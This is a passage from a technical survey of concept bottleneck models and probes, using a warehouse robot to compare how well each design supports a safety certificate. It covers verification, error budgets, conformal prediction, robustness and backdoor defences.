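The best evidence on how a residual affects interventions comes from much smaller models. Barbiero and colleagues trained four language models of 5 to 10 million parameters on simple stories, using 623 concepts, and compared them with an ordinary language model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

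| Model | Perplexity | Average effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, no residual | Over 10 times the ordinary model's | Strong |
| Unrestricted residual | Close to the ordinary model's | About a third of the CBM's |
| Steerling-like | Close to the ordinary model's | Weakest of the four |
| Isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About twice that with an unrestricted residual |

Without a residual, the concepts were far from enough to predict text. With an unrestricted residual, the model predicted text well but mostly stopped responding to its concepts. All four models predicted the concepts accurately, so concept accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

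The isolated design trains the concept part on its own loss and trains the residual only to correct that part's errors. No training signal flows back from the residual to the concepts. Another loss encourages edits to have the same effect with or without the residual, but the residual can still outweigh an edit.

The Steerling-like model's low score should be read with some caution, because the researchers changed its concepts by adding vectors to early layers but changed the other models' concepts directly. In another test, turning a group of concepts off or on changed the probability of related words more sharply in this model than in any of the others.

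The evidence for Steerling-8B itself is indirect. In the last third of the main training run, the correlation between its labelled and unlabelled parts rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 on the measure in the table above. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking of the text and the declining use of true concepts. In the second phase, they added a penalty on correlation between the residual and the labelled concepts, and the measure fell to 1.546.

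A model can hold a second copy of a concept even when the correlation is zero. For example, suppose an unlabelled variable is 0 when the concept is absent, and +1 or −1 equally often when it is present. The variable has no correlation with the concept, but its value is enough to tell whether the concept is present. Right angles did not rule out a second copy in Balloch's model either.

Barbiero and colleagues also tested which labelled concepts Steerling-8B uses, and found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. They left the unlabelled concepts out of the calculation, so the result does not show how much of the full model's output passes through labelled ones. The number may also partly reflect geometry, because the test checks whether the directions in which the output can change lie within those in which the chosen concepts can change. Any set with at least as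 many independent concepts as output directions will pass, regardless of its labels, just as enough random concepts can reproduce a network's activations.

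## Whether a bottleneck is easier to certify than a probe

To show that the warehouse robot will not drive while a person is in the aisle, its engineers need an argument that leads from facts about the model to facts about people. It has five premises:

1. The rule holds for the predicted concepts: whenever the model predicts "person in the aisle", the wheel speed is zero.
2. The predicted concepts match the real ones, with a known error rate, in the warehouse where the robot works.
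3. The model's forecasts and decisions depend on nothing except the predicted concepts.
4. The concepts are enough to describe the hazard and to foresee it.
5. The match survives changed conditions, deliberate attacks and further training.

Some rules can be certified even if the model depends on information outside its named concepts. For example, if the current value of "person" directly triggers a robot's brake, the robot stops regardless of that other information. But a robot that has to slow down before somebody steps out relies on a forecast. If the forecast also depends on unnamed information, a proof that considers only the named concepts can be wrong about it.

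How well the premises hold depends on the design. The four designs compared here are probes on a frozen latent world model, a joint soft bottleneck, an independent hard bottleneck, and a symbolic concept state with hand-written transition rules, as in concept-grounded world models.

### Proving a rule over predicted concepts

The first premise is easy to check when the bottleneck has only a few hard concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a program can run the label predictor on every one. A symbolic concept state also suits a verifier because its rules are already in logical form. A soft bottleneck passes on continuous values, so the verifier has to check whole ranges of values at once.

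Similar proofs are possible for a network without a bottleneck. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear map from an ordinary image classifier's activations to those of CLIP. Captions that mention a concept, such as "metallic", give a direction in CLIP's activations, and a picture's score for that concept is how closely its mapped activations point in that direction. They wrote requirements such as "whenever the classifier predicts 'truck', 'metallic' scores higher than 'ears'". Because the map and the classifier's last layer are both linear, they could search for counterexamples with linear programming, and each search took a few seconds at most.

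The search covered only a box of activations, bounded by the lowest and highest values each activation took in real pictures of a class. If a truck looked unlike any in those pictures, its activations could fall outside the box. Mangal and colleagues also say that their proof is sound only relative to the concept map, which they checked statistically by counting how often the expected comparisons held in test pictures.

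In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) include a separate network in the specification. To express "the car must slow down at a stop sign", they train a second network to detect stop signs, then use a verifier to prove that the driving network slows down whenever the detector reports one. They advise training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. If both networks had learned to ignore signs partly covered by snow, the proof would succeed and the car would still drive past such signs. Neither a probe nor a concept layer provides this independent check, because a probe reads the activations of the model under test and a concept layer is part of that model.

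Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verified a driving rule on dashcam images. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake for a red light or a car in front. The probability that the two networks' outputs satisfy it is

$$p = p_{\text{brake}} + p_{\text{accelerate}}\,(1-p_{\text{red}})(1-p_{\text{car}}).$$

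If the four probabilities are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, then $p = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.724$. The verifier computes how far $p$ could fall if each pixel changed by up to a set amount, and passes the image if $p$ stays above 0.5 under every such change.

| Largest change per pixel | Images that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
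| 0.001 | 0.0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, even the largest change in the table is smaller than one brightness step of an 8-bit camera, which is about 0.004. The networks may be more robust than the table shows, because the method uses cautious approximations. Exact bounds can require checking $2^n$ combinations for $n$ network outputs.

The check can also pass when the detector is wrong about the road. Suppose the detector misses a red light, giving both "red light" and "car in front" a probability of 0.05, and the other network accelerates with a probability of 0.95. Then $p$ is about 0.91, so the rule appears to hold.

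### The error budget

The second premise needs a number. Suppose the robot tracks ten concepts over a run of 100 steps, and the engineers accept a 1% chance that any prediction in the run is wrong. That is 1,000 predictions. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the errors are related (this is called the union bound). If the engineers divide the risk equally, each prediction may be wrong with a probability of at most

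$$\epsilon = \frac{0.01}{10 \times 100} = 0.00001.$$

An encoder with error rate $\epsilon$ gets through $n$ independent tests without a mistake with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Once this probability is below 5%, a clean result rules out an error rate of $\epsilon$ or more at 95% confidence. Solving for $n$ gives

$$(1-\epsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{\epsilon} = 300{,}000.$$

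Each concept needs about 300,000 error-free tests. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 474,000. If the engineers want 95% confidence in all ten error rates together, each concept needs about 530,000 error-free tests. The tests must come from separate occasions, not neighbouring frames.

Narrower claims require less testing. Engineers can test complete runs and count a run as failed if any of its 1,000 predictions is wrong. About 300 independent runs without a failure then support the 1% limit directly. However, that result covers only runs of the same kind, so the engineers cannot reuse it for a rule that applies over longer runs.

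They can also count only dangerous errors. A person is in the aisle in 2% of frames, so a budget of 0.00001 per frame allows the encoder to miss the person in 0.05% of those frames. Testing that takes about 6,000 error-free frames with a person in them. The frames have to represent the people the robot will meet, so 6,000 pictures of people in yellow vests would not show that the encoder detects a visitor in a grey coat.

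A 1% risk per run is also lenient. A robot that makes 1,000 such runs a day could err in ten of them, though most errors would not hurt anyone.

Existing concept encoders far exceed this error budget. The joint model for bird photographs had a concept error of 3.1%, about 3,100 times the budget. Over its 112 concepts, the union bound on the probability of at least one error is $112 \times 0.031 \approx 3.5$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the errors were independent, the model would get all 112 concepts right in only $0.969^{112}$, or about 3%, of pictures.

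Real errors are correlated. Havasi and colleagues' soft joint model got every concept right in about 48% of pictures, probably because one wrong guess about the species produces many wrong attributes at once. The engineers therefore have to measure how often the whole list is right. The 3.1% error rate is also not quite the one they need, because it measures disagreement with species-level labels rather than with what each picture shows.

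How errors add up also depends on the rule that combines the concepts. In one task in *Measuring What Matters*, a model checks Sudoku boards with 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are, so one error is enough to reject a valid board. If errors are independent and occur at rate $\epsilon$, this happens with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$, or about 24% when $\epsilon$ is 1%. A 16-by-16 board needs 48 concepts, which raises the probability to 38%. *Measuring What Matters* also counts a language model as a concept bottleneck if it answers a fixed list of questions before a rule decides whether an agent may act. The same arithmetic applies to these models.

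None of these calculations depends on how the concept predictor was trained. A probe and a bottleneck with the same error rate need the same number of tests, even though the bottleneck learned its concepts earlier.

### Conformal guarantees

Another approach is to let the model give several answers when it is unsure. Conformal prediction turns any score into a set of possible values that contains the true one with a chosen probability. To apply it, engineers run the model on $n$ labelled calibration examples and record how unusual the true answer looked to the model each time. They sort these scores from low to high and take the one at position

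$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. It misses the true answer with a probability of at most $\alpha$, provided that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples. For the warehouse, the set for "person" might be {no}, {yes} or {no, yes}, and the robot could drive only when it is {no}.

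*Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies conformal prediction to both the concepts and the final output of a trained bottleneck. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) applies it only to the output, so its guarantee does not cover whether the concepts are right. In that design, an input far from every class's typical concept values can get an empty prediction set, which in effect means the model gives no answer.

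Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, build sets of complete concept lists. Because errors add up here too, they allow each of the $k$ concepts a miss rate of $\beta/k$ for a total of $\beta$. They then remove every concept list that implies an output outside the set built for the output. For example, if the output set for the sum of two digits contains only 10 and 12, they remove the pair (4, 7), which adds up to 11.

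| Task | Single best list fully right | Average number of lists in the set | Sets that contain the true list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 47% | 2.9 | 83% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 43% | 5.9 | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 53.5 | 83% |
| Digit sums, no concept labels in training | 13% | 12.1 | 90% |

With miss rates of 10% for both the concepts and the output, the theory guarantees at least 80% coverage when the rules are correct, so the sets work as intended. But a safety case needs far higher coverage, and the sets are already large. On the restaurant reviews, a verifier would have to consider about 50 possible situations at once.

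A much lower miss rate takes a lot of data. With $\alpha = 0.00001$ and fewer than 99,999 calibration examples, the threshold's position exceeds $n$, so the set has to include every answer. This minimum is about a third of the 300,000 tests above because the guarantee is weaker, holding on average over possible calibration samples rather than with 95% confidence for the sample the engineers have.

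The guarantee is also an average over inputs. People are in the aisle in only 2% of frames, so a prediction set for "person" could be right in 99% of all frames and still miss the person in half of the frames that contain one. Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately on frames with a person. This also works for a probe, because the method needs only scores and labels.

### What else the output depends on

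A bottleneck's main advantage over a probe concerns the third premise. Without a side channel, Koh and colleagues' architecture guarantees that premise for the values in the concept layer, whatever the input. Leakage weakens this guarantee much more in a joint soft bottleneck than in an independent hard one.

Fitting a probe gives no such guarantee. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of language models contribute to a linear probe's score and which contribute to the model's answer. Removing the components that only the probe relied on usually lowered its score, but changed no answers in three of the four settings and 25% of answers in the fourth. Removing the components that only the answer relied on changed every answer but left the probe's score almost unchanged. An engineer watching only the probe would have missed this change in the model's behavior.

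A post-hoc probe is fitted after the model is trained, so the task does not train the model to hide information in the probe's score. Fitting the probe rewards only agreement with the concept labels. The score can still vary with other things, as the scores of a sequentially trained encoder do, but no part of the model has learned to use that variation. The probe loses this advantage if engineers later train the model against its score.

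Engineers can also connect a probe to the controls, so that the wheels stop whenever the probe's rounded answer is "yes". This brake depends only on that answer, so for this one decision the engineers have in effect added a hard bottleneck to a finished model. The model's forecasts still use all the latent variables, so the brake does not help with the person who has not stepped out yet.

Bottlenecks are also easier to intervene on, because a user overwrites one value instead of searching for suitable activations. But Almudévar and colleagues point out that the value to write is not well defined if the variable contains information beyond its concept. A hard concept has exactly one value that means "yes", while a leaky "person" variable can have several.

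### Using probes to audit a bottleneck

Probes can also test what a concept layer contains and help trace where that information came from. Saralajew and colleagues froze the concept scores of several bird models and fitted probes that predicted the species from them. With an ordinary encoder, a probe could identify the species of 72% of the birds. When each score came from a single small patch of the picture, this fell to 43%, close to the 37.5% achievable from the annotators' own concept labels. Training the scores on the species task raised the figure again and lowered concept accuracy.

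Their probes also confirmed that concept embedding models rely on their vectors, since the concept scores shown to users were not enough to reproduce the models' predictions.

The Oracle Impurity Score, from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), also relies on probes for its audit. With 112 concepts, this means checking 12,432 ordered pairs of concepts.

An audit that finds no leakage is only weak evidence that there is none. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested methods that edit a network's activations to remove a concept while preserving the task. On Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, most methods satisfied a limit on what one linear probe could recover. But most of the methods still showed high leakage when the researchers fitted separate probes for each value of the task label.

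Suppose that when a robot should stop, a hidden variable is 1 at night and 0 by day, and when the robot should drive, these values are reversed. If all four cases are equally common, the variable alone can't be used to tell whether it is night. But it can be used to tell perfectly if we look only at frames where the robot should stop. An auditor who fits only one probe to all the frames will conclude that the variable doesn't leak this information.

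### Hazards without a name

The fourth premise is mostly about the choice of concepts. If nobody has named "worker behind the end shelf", the engineers can't state a rule about that worker under any design. The designs differ in what happens after a concept has been left out.

A frozen world model may already represent the hidden worker, because it was trained to predict what the camera would show. Once the engineers think of the concept, they can label some recordings and fit another probe in an afternoon, without changing the model. With a bottleneck, they would have to add a unit, extend the labels, retrain at least the label predictor, and repeat the tests.

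A hard bottleneck that lacks the concept will forecast poorly when people step out from behind the shelf, so ordinary accuracy tests may reveal the gap. Leakage in a joint soft bottleneck can hide that gap. A symbolic concept state needs both the missing concept and a correct rule for how it changes.

Bortolotti and colleagues show the effect of a gap in a collection of objects and animals where dogs have the same concept values as horses, and cars the same as trucks. Correct concepts therefore determine the correct class only 80% of the time. With miss rates of 10%, the guaranteed coverage for the class falls from 80% to $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = 62\%$. In practice, the sets contained the correct class 89% of the time. The researchers knew about this gap because they had built it in, but the engineers of a warehouse robot would first have to find theirs.

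### Stability is not correctness

Most formal results about concept models concern stability, which means that an answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A stable answer can still be wrong. If an encoder reported "no person" for the visitor in the grey coat, the robot would hit the visitor even if a verifier had correctly proved that no small change to the picture alters that report.

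Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared the stability of post-hoc CBMs with that of standard classifiers on the same base network. They used randomized smoothing, in which a program adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the smoothed answer cannot change within a distance of

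$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the distance is about 0.13. Here the input is the list of numbers from which an image generator draws a picture. They used a related method for changes to the concepts in the generator, such as a different wing colour.

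The bottleneck did not consistently help. On birds, the standard classifier's certified distance was generally larger than the bottleneck's for changes to the generator's input, and similar or larger for changes to concepts. On ten easily distinguished classes of objects and animals, both models were almost perfectly stable. The bottleneck resisted direct attacks on the generator's input better than the standard classifier did, but resisted attacks on the concepts less well. Zhang and colleagues used only artificial pictures on which the two models agreed, and took the shared answer as the reference. A picture that both models misread in the same way would therefore count as a success if the answer was stable.

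Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, proved a more general result for a bottleneck whose label predictor is a probabilistic model of the concepts and the class. Suppose the concepts are independent given the input. If an attack can shift the predicted probabilities of concept $k$ by at most $\Delta_k$ on average, it can shift those of the output by at most $\sum_k \Delta_k$. With ten concepts and a shift of 0.002 each, the output shifts by at most 0.02. The label predictor adds no weakness of its own, so engineers can concentrate on the encoder. However, the bound measures only stability, so it is zero for an encoder whose predictions are wrong but never shift under attack.

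They also built a version that tolerates some wrong concepts, much as an error-correcting code tolerates wrong digits. A no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash, so the model can still recognise it if an attack makes "red" look like "blue". If the usual concept lists of any two classes differ in at least $d$ places, the model can absorb

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong concepts, or two when $d$ is 5. This does not help with the warehouse rule. An empty aisle and an aisle with a person in it may differ in only one concept, and then $r$ is zero.

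### Attack, changed conditions and further training

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) found that attackers can alter the concepts a model predicts by making changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice. Their paper, *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, proposes training on such altered inputs as a defence. Probes have no special protection against these attacks, since their outputs also depend on a neural network's response to the input.

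A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it encounters a particular trigger. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) studies triggers made of concept values. Its defence divides the concepts into groups and combines the predictions of several classifiers, so a trigger with three concepts can corrupt at most three groups. Below a certain trigger size, the defence provably keeps the output unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts are true.

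Certifying a model against changed conditions is harder, because nobody can list them all in advance. The covariate-shift bound limits the error under new conditions, but part of the bound can't be computed without concept labels from those conditions. Conformal guarantees also no longer hold when the new inputs stop resembling the calibration examples. A design with a side channel is also subject to leakage poisoning, so correcting every concept by hand may not repair the output.

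The designs differ in how much the engineers must retest after further training. A probe is fitted to one set of activations, so any update to the world model can make its readout wrong, and the engineers have to refit and retest it. Joint training of a bottleneck on new task data can change what a concept score means, even if the concept loss barely changes. With an independent hard bottleneck, the engineers can freeze the encoder and retrain only the label predictor. The 300,000 tests per concept then remain valid as long as the robot's surroundings and routes stay similar. The engineers can change the rules of a symbolic concept state without retraining, but they still have to test the encoder again in a new warehouse.

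A bottleneck is easier to certify than a probe in some respects. Mainly, it is easier to show that the output depends on the concepts and, when the concept values are hard, to prove the rule. It is no easier to show that the concepts are true. The table assumes that none of the bottlenecks has a side channel.

| Premise | Probe on a frozen model | Joint soft bottleneck | Independent hard bottleneck | Symbolic concept state |
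|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule holds for predicted concepts | Provable if the network after the probe is small or linear | Provable with a solver for continuous values | Provable by trying every combination, if concepts are few | Provable from the written rules |
| Predicted concepts match real ones | Statistical tests only | Statistical tests only | Statistical tests only | Statistical tests only |
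| The output depends on nothing else | No, except for a brake that uses only the probe's answer | Only for the values in the layer, which may leak | Yes for the 0s and 1s, though these can contain mistakes related to the label | Yes for the encoded values, which fixed rules cannot learn to decode |
| The concepts are sufficient | Adding a concept is cheap, but unnamed information still affects forecasts | Leakage can hide a missing concept | A missing concept tends to show up as lower accuracy | Requires complete rules and a fully visible state |
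| The match survives change | Any update to the model calls for new tests | Task training can alter the concepts | The encoder can stay frozen while the label predictor changes | Rules can change freely, but new surroundings call for new tests |
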